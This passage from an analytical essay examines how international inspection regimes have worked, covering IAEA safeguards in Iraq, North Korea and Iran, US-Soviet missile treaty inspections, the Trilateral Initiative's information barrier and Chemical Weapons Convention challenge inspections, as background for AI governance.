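The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little in the 1960s, but both had seen allies acquire the bomb and become harder to lead. France tested a weapon in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China, which had received Soviet nuclear help until 1959, tested one in 1964 after breaking with Moscow. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) traces the superpowers' cooperation on the NPT to this experience.

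Coe and Vaynman combine two familiar accounts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One describes it as a grand bargain, in which most states give up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament, and the other as a cartel, in which the states that have the weapons keep everyone else from getting them. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither arrangement would work alone. Some states will refuse the bargain and have to be coerced, and coercion fails if one superpower protects the states that the other is pressuring. But the superpowers can coerce only a few states at a time, so most must comply willingly.

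Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 states could build a bomb and the superpowers can coerce at most five of them. If 36 accept the bargain, the superpowers can coerce the other four. If only 20 accept, they cannot credibly threaten the other 20, and some of those that accepted may reconsider. Inspections help with both problems because they identify the states that need coercing and reassure the others that their neighbours are keeping the bargain.

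The negotiations fit this account. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the treaty. Both left the article on inspections blank because the governments had not yet agreed on it, and they filled it in the following January. They also cooperated against a state outside the treaty. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, Western governments applied pressure, and South Africa abandoned the site.

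Coe and Vaynman also assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it. The data supported their predictions, and their theory implies that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially, contrary to earlier studies. More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. Collusion cannot explain that whole gap, since alliances and expense gave many governments their own reasons to stop. The collusion was also incomplete. During the 1980s the United States tolerated much of Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

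In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in limiting the bomb's spread. In both accounts, the common interest came before the inspectorate.

### Why they did not do the work themselves

In the 1950s the United States sold reactors and fuel under agreements that let its own officials inspect how the buyers used them. In the 1960s it began to transfer this work, which it already knew how to do, to the IAEA. Many of the transfer agreements let the United States resume inspections if the agency could no longer carry them out.

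One reason great powers left inspections to the IAEA was that it could go where their own inspectors could not. The Soviet Union would not have let Americans inspect Poland's reactors, and West Germany would not have let Soviet officials inspect its own. West Germany worried that even international inspectors might pass industrial secrets to competitors. The IAEA's 1971 model agreement addressed this concern by limiting routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and allowing states to reject individual inspectors. These limits made inspections acceptable to the main industrial states, but they later helped Iraq hide its nuclear weapons program.

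Even a close partnership did not guarantee a great power good access. American scientists visited Israel's Dimona reactor almost every year from 1961 to 1969, on Israel's terms, and did not find the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium. The agency might have done no better under the same terms. But an American president who pressed for tougher inspections risked the friendship each time, whereas an NPT member has already accepted the agency's rules.

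Few other governments would also have trusted a superpower's verdict on its own allies. The bargain that Coe and Vaynman describe depends on states believing that their neighbours have kept it, and most of those neighbours are not allied with a superpower.

Inspection is cheap by military standards, and member states share the cost. In the early 2020s the IAEA spent about €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, and the United States paid about a quarter of that. Rich governments can also support the activities they favour through voluntary contributions, which routinely add a tenth or more to the regular budget.

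Funding the IAEA also gives great powers influence over it. When the agency's General Conference rejected Israel's credentials in September 1982, the United States walked out and suspended its payments. It returned the next year, after the Director General confirmed that Israel remained a full member. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran's mission in Vienna has cited declassified American documents as evidence that threats to the budget protected Israel from suspension. Iran has an interest in saying so, but the American walkout and suspension of payments were public. They concerned Israel's membership and are not evidence that the United States changed what inspectors reported.

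### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found its declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site, where the inspectors had no practical way to look. The Board could in theory have asked for a special inspection, but the agency had never used one to search for undeclared plants.

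After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that the IAEA did inspect. It hoped to build a bomb before the inspectors discovered the loss, but the war ended the attempt. The plan exposed a weakness in the timetable, because inspectors came only every six months and a government could divert material the day after a visit.

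The ceasefire gave inspectors far greater powers than any safeguards agreement did. In June 1991 they tried to enter two military sites that American intelligence had identified. At the second, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads as they photographed trucks driving off with uranium enrichment equipment. In September another team found documents on the design of a bomb, and Iraqi forces held them in a Baghdad car park for four days. The IAEA removed the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium in 1994. By 1998 it saw no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of weapons material.

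The inspectors succeeded in large part because the Security Council was united in 1991 and Iraq had just lost a war. Their success persuaded member states that routine inspections should search for undeclared material as well as count what states had declared.

### North Korea and the Additional Protocol

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying reactors, but it did not let inspections begin until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, obtaining about 90 grams. The IAEA's chemical analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, so it might have hidden more.

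The agency needed a member's intelligence to take the matter further. American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which would have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, showed the photographs to the Board, which called for a special inspection. North Korea refused and on 12 March announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

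The Council asked North Korea to reconsider and imposed no sanctions. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The IAEA monitored the freeze on terms the two governments had agreed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the false declaration within months of starting work, but enforcement, which was never their responsibility, failed afterwards.

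The Board responded to both cases by extending the agency's powers. In 1992 it reaffirmed the right to special inspections and changed the rule on new plants. States previously had to submit a plant's design about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when construction was nearly complete. They must now submit it as soon as they decide to build.

The larger change was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit places outside the agreed strategic points, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. This lets them check whether a state has left anything out of its declaration, while the original system mostly checked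 whether the declaration was correct.

However, the IAEA's authority grew only with each state's consent. The Board could not impose the Additional Protocol, and a government that wants to hide nuclear activities can decline to sign it. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol for some years, then stopped in February 2021. Since then, the IAEA has been unable to give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

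### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

Inspectors in Iraq depended on governments for intelligence throughout the 1990s. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane to UNSCOM, the commission that inspected Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles. From 1996, UNSCOM also used equipment from member governments to intercept the communications of the Iraqi units that were hiding evidence. These units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts were useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

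In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's remote monitoring system to spy on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq had accused the inspectors of espionage for years, and governments that had dismissed the charge now had to take it seriously. The inspectors had already withdrawn on 16 December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing, and Iraq did not let inspectors back for almost four years.

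Iraq had stopped cooperating months before newspapers reported the spying, so the spying did not by itself end the inspections, but it did make UNSCOM impossible to restore. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil revenue. By spying, the United States had obtained intelligence on a hostile army but lost an inspectorate that could have told it what weapons Iraq still had.

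Without inspectors in Iraq, US intelligence agencies mistakenly concluded in 2002 that the country had revived its weapons programmes. Inspectors returned that November, and UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections without finding weapons stockpiles. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. Its own survey team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

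The earlier calculation on credibility implies that outsiders would believe a finding like ElBaradei's, since the most powerful member plainly did not want it. The finding also shows the limit of the agency's authority, because the United States could not change it but was still free to go to war.

### Iran from the 2015 agreement to the strikes

The IAEA Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, after Iran failed to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared work. China and Russia voted for the referral. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran did not, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions.

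In 2015 Iran agreed with the Security Council's five permanent members and Germany to limit its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accept closer inspections. The Council's resolution, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ended the earlier sanctions as soon as the Council received an IAEA report confirming that Iran had taken the first steps. The Council had in effect let the inspectors decide when its sanctions would end. They delivered the report in January 2016.

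The United States left the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. It gradually withdrew the additional access it had given inspectors, so they could see much less of the programme as it expanded.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The finding did not authorise either attack. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

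The 2015 resolution also included a procedure for restoring the old sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and UN measures returned on 28 September, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Warns US, E3 Against New IAEA Resolution* noted. Russia and China disputed that the restoration was valid, but under the rule they had accepted in 2015, their vetoes could not stop it.

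### Inspections in Iran in late 2026

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, then agreed in Cairo that September on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites. On 20 November the IAEA's Board demanded precise information on Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

In February 2026 the agency used commercial satellite images to observe regular traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency still does not know its exact location. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped completely until June, when they resumed at the Bushehr power plant.

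The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi interpreted an interim US-Iran deal as requiring access for inspectors. Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors again visited only Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA Board's November meeting.

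The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025, which set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium. They also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium Iran already had. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported that the agency believed more than 200 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent remained at one site, enough for four or five weapons after further enrichment. By November 2026 the agency had been unable to verify the stock for 17 months, far longer than its one-month detection goal. Satellite images of a tunnel entrance don't show how much uranium is inside.

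The IAEA has not accused Iran of diverting this uranium to a weapon. It said in its report of 13 November only that it could not rule out diversion (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In the same report, Grossi suggested gradual steps towards the inspectors' return. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under attack while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

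Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. What happened to UNSCOM makes the accusation easier for other governments to believe, though it does not prove it. Even an inspector who shares nothing in private must report the location and quantity of uranium to a Board that includes the United States. Iran therefore has a reason to fear honest inspections while it expects more bombing, in addition to any reason it may have to hide a weapons programme.

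On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which had supported the 2006 referral, voted against this one and joined Iran in stating that the new referral had no legal basis. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged it unlikely that the Council would act.

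Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this change when the great powers stop colluding. The inspectors can still report, and the Board can still find a violation, but a state has less to fear from either if one great power protects it. The comparison is not a clean test, because in 2006 nobody had bombed the sites that the inspectors wanted to see. Russia and China could have objected to the attacks and still not wanted Iran to have a bomb.

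## Why nuclear powers inspect each other's weapons themselves

The NPT does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but all five have signed "voluntary offer" agreements with the IAEA. Each state lists facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency chooses among them. The United States leaves out any site with direct significance for national security. It can also add or remove facilities as it sees fit, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a guide by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants.

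The American list has included more than 200 facilities, but the IAEA has selected only a few. In 2022 it had safeguards at one American storage site. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace lists ten safeguarded facilities across the five states that year, including three each in France and Britain, two in China and one in Russia. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes there. It has little reason to make many, since a state that already has a nuclear arsenal does not need to divert civilian uranium to get one. According to NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA tends to choose plants involved in international trade or where it can improve its methods.

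NRC's *U.S.–IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains that the United States offered to accept IAEA inspections to reassure West Germany and other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. China and Russia offer less. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace notes that their versions of the Additional Protocol do not provide for the short-notice visits that the protocol allows elsewhere.

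Great powers have accepted invasive nuclear inspections when the inspectors worked for a rival. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) observes that the IAEA's model applies largely to regional powers and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. That is true of international inspectors and nuclear weapons, though the great powers did admit such inspectors to their chemical plants.

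### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors from each side checked the other's declared numbers, watched crews destroy the missiles and confirmed that bases had closed. Each side could also make short-notice visits, at first 20 a year and eventually 10. American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, checking what left it, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

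The American and Soviet governments had little use for an international inspectorate. Each had to convince only the other that it was complying, and each trusted its own officers more than anyone else's. Each also admitted the other's inspectors in exchange for sending its own, so if one refused an inspection, the other could immediately do the same. An international inspectorate could not have retaliated this way because it would have had no missiles of its own to close to inspectors.

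An international body might have been more useful after 2001, when inspections ended as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made its own accusations, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Other governments had to judge the dispute largely on American intelligence. A permanent international inspectorate could have given them independent evidence, but both powers would have had to keep admitting outsiders to missile sites long after the banned missiles were gone.

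### New START

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and bases. Between exchanges they notified each other when a missile moved or changed status, and by early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 notifications. Each side could check the notifications with its satellites, and the treaty forbade the other to interfere. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites.

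At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to examine. The hosts then opened the missile's nose, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The inspectors had ten checks a year for hundreds of missiles. If a state had overloaded one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and thirty checks over three years would have had a 96 per cent chance.

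Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 for five years, but Russia suspended its part in the monitoring in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Ukraine had just attacked Russian bomber bases, with Western help according to President Vladimir Putin, and he complained that the Americans wanted to inspect them. Iran makes a similar complaint about its bombed nuclear sites. Russia might have accepted neutral inspectors more easily than American officers, but only if the inspectors had kept what they saw at the bases from the United States. They too would have needed Russian consent to enter.

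In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, urged the United States to accept the offer and add the verification it lacked. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The following month, the *Hiroshima Report 2026* (Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, 2026) noted that no nuclear arms control framework remained between the two countries. Each now relies on national technical means, which can count silos and submarines but are much less able to show how many warheads a missile carries.

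### Why inspection can make an agreement impossible

Two rivals that arm against each other often end up roughly where a negotiated limit would have left them, only poorer. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals still fail to agree because inspectors checking for cheating may also see where a state's defences are weak, which helps an attacker. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain the failure, since a state can let its rival inspect as closely as the rival likes. An agreement has to be transparent enough to deter cheating and secure enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the peace than use what it has learned.

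The earlier example on detection can be extended to show how these requirements conflict. In that example, an agreement needed at least a 0.67 chance of catching a cheat, national technical means provided 0.5, and honest cooperation was worth 7.5 points. Now let an attack be worth 2 points to a state that knows only what its satellites show, plus 2 points for every 0.1 that inspections add to the chance of detection. The inspecting state prefers peace until detection reaches about 0.77, so any level between 0.67 and 0.77 will do. If inspectors learn twice as much of military value, attack becomes the better choice at about 0.64. No level of inspection then works, because the inspected state becomes too exposed before the inspections are good enough to deter cheating. (The example holds the punishment for a caught cheat fixed.)

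In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is cheating, however tempting it is to cheat. Perfect monitoring in the model alerts the rival at once, so a state that cheats does no better than if it had armed openly without an agreement. The earlier example gave a different result because the cheating state gained for a full round before anyone responded. Coe and Vaynman's result is less reassuring for a weapon that a state could finish between two inspections.

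They test the argument on three periods:

- **Between the world wars**, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, since spies could see a battleship under construction for years. They could not agree on armies or aircraft, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be put to military use and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed inspections that would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", as the head of its navy put it, and show France how little a British promise of defence was worth.
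- **During the Cold War**, a proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation produced the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements of 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the spy satellites that had improved in between.
- **In Iraq after 1991**, captured recordings show Saddam Hussein's officials discussing whether inspectors' requests endangered the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or to the service that guarded him.

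The INF negotiations are their best evidence, because the outcome changed when the proposed inspections did. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet officials in its factories on those terms. In the second round, it proposed continuous monitoring at a single plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones made there. Soviet leaders also dropped their objections, because they had concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

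This last detail complicates the theory. The inspections became less revealing, but the Soviet government also changed its mind about what it had to fear, and the case cannot show which mattered more. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, a larger role in making agreements possible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the design of inspections matters only once both governments are open to a deal. This seems to explain the end of New START better than a problem with the inspections, which had worked for nine years.

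Another assumption of the model is that a government punishes the cheating it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty five years before withdrawing from it, which gives this argument some support. An international inspectorate that reported violations openly would make them harder to overlook, and a government that valued its freedom to overlook them would see this as a drawback.

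Coe and Vaynman consider whether a third party could avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it. The experience of UNSCOM makes the second hard to believe.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA spent six years working on a way to limit what even honest inspectors could learn. After the Cold War, both countries had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their weapons required. The United States had placed 12 tonnes under its voluntary offer agreement with the IAEA in 1993, but could withdraw it at any time. In September 1996 the three parties announced the Trilateral Initiative, which would let the IAEA monitor surplus weapon material permanently. Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible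 for the work, describes it in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001).

Converting the material into forms that held no secrets might have taken decades, so the two countries wanted the IAEA to accept it sooner, including intact parts from dismantled warheads. The working group examined every measurement method it could find and concluded that the raw data from any of them could reveal a weapon's design. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, and the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others build a bomb.

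It settled on an information barrier, a system that measures an object in full but shows inspectors only whether it passed. The version for plutonium worked as follows:

1. The hosts placed a closed container inside a shielded box, so that inspectors never saw the object.
2. A gamma-ray detector checked that it contained plutonium, and that the plutonium was weapons-grade. The test was whether it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
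3. A neutron counter, combined with the gamma-ray readings, measured the mass.
4. A computer inside the box compared each result with a public reference value and lit a green lamp for a pass or a red one for a failure. Opening the box disabled the system.

With a threshold of 2 kg, for instance, inspectors would see the same green light whether the container held 3 kg or 5 kg. They would learn that it held a significant amount of weapons-grade plutonium, but could not confirm that it had come from a warhead. The parties had considered checking warheads themselves and decided that the security problems were too great.

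The parties also accepted a much looser standard than the IAEA applies to other states. In a later article, *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea reports that they designed their sampling to detect the loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock. In a stock of 34 tonnes, that is 340 kg, or more than forty of the "significant quantities" that inspectors look for elsewhere. The looser standard made sense for states that already had thousands of warheads, since a few more would not change the balance between them.

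The hardest problem was getting the inspectors to trust the pass-or-fail lamp. The host country would accept only equipment built on its own territory and certified by its own security officials, who might have rigged it. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, the host might take it apart to look for spying devices and never give it back. The parties agreed to design, build and test the system together. The IAEA would also test it on plutonium samples that should pass and others that should fail. In 2001 Shea still called this the agency's most challenging task.

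### Why nobody used it

By November 2001, according to Shea, the two governments were close to approving a model agreement under which a state could not withdraw material once submitted. But the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that NPT members had adopted in 2000, which included the initiative, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. In September 2002 the parties declared the study a success and ended it. Neither country went on to sign an agreement with the IAEA.

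The working group said in its final report that it had found no technical obstacle. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, agrees that the loss of political support was decisive, but he notes that the parties had still not settled how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay or when material had become unusable for weapons. American and Russian laboratories continued on their own and demonstrated a prototype of the barrier in 2009. Tests the following year satisfied Russian security officials that it would keep the host's secrets. The IAEA never authenticated the prototype, so international inspectors still had not been shown that they could trust its results. The initiative never produced a version for uranium.

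The United States and Russia could have used a similar device to check each other's stocks. The IAEA's role was to assure the other NPT members that the reductions were real and permanent. One unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year, which is trivial beside either country's military budget. Giving up the right to take the material back was a larger sacrifice, and a government that didn't care much about the disarmament agenda had little to gain in return.

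### The plutonium agreement

A separate deal, the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000, also drew attention away from the initiative. Under it, the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, mainly by turning it into reactor fuel. A different team of American officials negotiated the agreement, and the IAEA heard of it only when the talks were nearly over. The text called for "early consultations" with the agency about verification, but Shea wrote in 2008 that none had taken place. In 2010, the two governments asked the IAEA to prepare for the verification role.

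Money was not the obstacle here either. Disposal was estimated in 2001 to cost the United States $6.6 billion and Russia about $2 billion over some 20 years. If the IAEA's work had cost $10 million a year throughout, it would have added little more than 2 per cent to the total.

The United States and Russia disagreed about what counted as disposing of plutonium. American experts thought sealing it in glass with highly radioactive waste would be enough. Russian experts replied that the United States could too easily recover it. The dispute returned when the United States abandoned its reactor-fuel plant and proposed to dilute the plutonium and bury it. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing unfriendly American actions, and formally ended it in 2025. IAEA inspectors could have confirmed how much plutonium each country had buried or burned, but the two governments would still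 have had to agree on whether burial was permanent enough.

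## When great powers admitted international inspectors

The failure of the Trilateral Initiative fits a broader claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who reviewed arms control treaties since 1868 to see how states might govern AI. They found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no military substitute. They argue that smaller states have accepted such limits because a great power's protection can make them safer than their own weapon would, while a great power has no comparable protector.

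### Three treaties that gave up little

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an apparent counterexample, because the great powers that signed it promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that these weapons could infect the side that used them and that nuclear weapons served the same purpose better. British analysts thought at the time that biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of hydrogen bombs. The ban also denied poorer states a cheap weapon. The convention has no inspections because its signatories thought verification was impossible, and they signed anyway because a violation would not have seriously threatened them.

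The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned the deployment of nuclear weapons in orbit, where other states could see them fairly easily, but not their development, which is harder to detect and to reverse. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the superpowers had largely given up on putting weapons in space by then. They argue that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 likewise limited American and Soviet missile defences that would not have worked well enough to change the strategic balance. The United States left that treaty in 2002, once missile defence had begun to look feasible.

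The argument is weakest on biological weapons. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the convention, so at least one great power thought these weapons worth having. The argument also risks being circular, because almost any weapon a nuclear power gives up can be said to have had a substitute. The British assessment is useful evidence because it shows what one government believed before it signed.

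### Destroying the chemical stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is a harder test. Emery-Xu and colleagues list it as having an "intrusive verification regime" but do not discuss it among the apparent counterexamples. The convention bans development as well as possession and applies the same rules to every member.

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of what all members declared. The two countries had planned to inspect each other's destruction work under a 1990 agreement, but it never took effect, and OPCW inspectors did the work instead. They checked the stores against each country's declaration and stayed at the destruction plants during operations to confirm what went in and that none of it was kept for weapons. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United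 States in July 2023, both after the final deadline of 2012.

The United States gave up a weapon it did not think it needed. In 1985, eight years before the convention, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and masks and protective suits had made gas less useful against a modern army. Emery-Xu and colleagues' main claim therefore still holds, though the inspections at the destruction plants are an exception to their view that great powers refuse invasive monitoring.

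The inspectors also visit civilian industry. Members must declare plants that make or handle chemicals on the convention's three lists, which range from nerve agents to bulk industrial chemicals. They must also declare many plants that make other organic chemicals. OPCW staff check the accuracy of these declarations in routine inspections. According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. By then it had inspected over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. All five permanent members of the Security Council must accept these visits, whereas they accept nuclear safeguards only through voluntary offers.

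### How a challenge inspection would work

Routine inspectors go only to places that a government has declared. For undeclared sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article allows any member to request a "challenge inspection" of any place under another member's control. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A permanent member of the Security Council can block action there by itself, but it would need the votes of 31 other governments to stop a challenge inspection.

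The detailed rules, in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, give the inspected state these deadlines at an undeclared site:

| Time | What the inspected state must do |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | It receives notice of the site |
| 12 hours after arrival | Begin recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | Accept the requested boundary or propose another |
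| 36 hours | Bring the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours | Provide access inside |

With the minimum notice, five days could pass between the warning and the first access. No one has to record what leaves the site during the first 24 hours. Once inspectors reach the boundary, they can photograph traffic, check departing vehicles and sample air, soil and waste water, but they cannot search people or private cars.

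Under a procedure called managed access, the team and the host negotiate what inspectors see inside the site. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their residues. It can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to enter. Inspectors who picked five of 20 buildings at random would have a 25 per cent chance of entering the only one that hid a violation. If four buildings were involved, the chance of entering at least one would be 72 per cent. The host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it keeps hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

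Restricted analysis, much like the information barrier for plutonium, lets inspectors learn whether a banned substance is present and little else. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) includes a British official's lessons from trial inspections at government sites. The official concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. Hosts who seemed too helpful, however, made the inspectors suspicious. Most trials involved only about ten inspectors, so they were a limited guide to inspecting a large military or industrial complex.

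### The American exemptions

Congress wanted more protection than managed access provides. Under the U.S. Code, the President may refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security. The convention lets a government protect secrets during a challenge inspection but requires it to allow the inspection, so a refusal would be hard to reconcile with the treaty.

If the owner of an American site withholds consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. This restriction is easier to defend because the convention allows for constitutional limits on searches. The U.S. Code also bars inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory abroad, so other members would have to trust analysis done in the United States. An FBI agent accompanies inspection teams, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Environmental and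 workplace-safety regulators may not join the teams, so companies need not worry that an arms control visit will turn into a domestic investigation.

These exemptions protect American secrets but somewhat reduce American security. Any government that wanted to keep inspectors out could pass a similar law and cite the United States as precedent.

### Why nobody has requested one

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States over the US base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. Tucker thought politics, the need to protect intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory inspection would influence any decision to request one. He also reported that some officials and analysts worried the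 procedure would stop deterring violations if it remained unused.

Requesting an inspection can also weaken the accuser's case. Suppose, for illustration, that other governments think an accusation is 80 per cent likely to be true, and that inspectors would find evidence of a real violation half the time and never report a false one. If the inspectors find nothing, the likelihood falls to 67 per cent. A government that is sure of its intelligence may therefore prefer to leave the accusation untested.

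*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018, after the chemical attack on Douma. Instead, they bombed Syrian sites a week after the attack, and the article questions their choice of one target. Inspectors could have gathered evidence about that site, but they could not have punished Syria for the attack, which was one of the allies' aims.

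### The disputes over Russia

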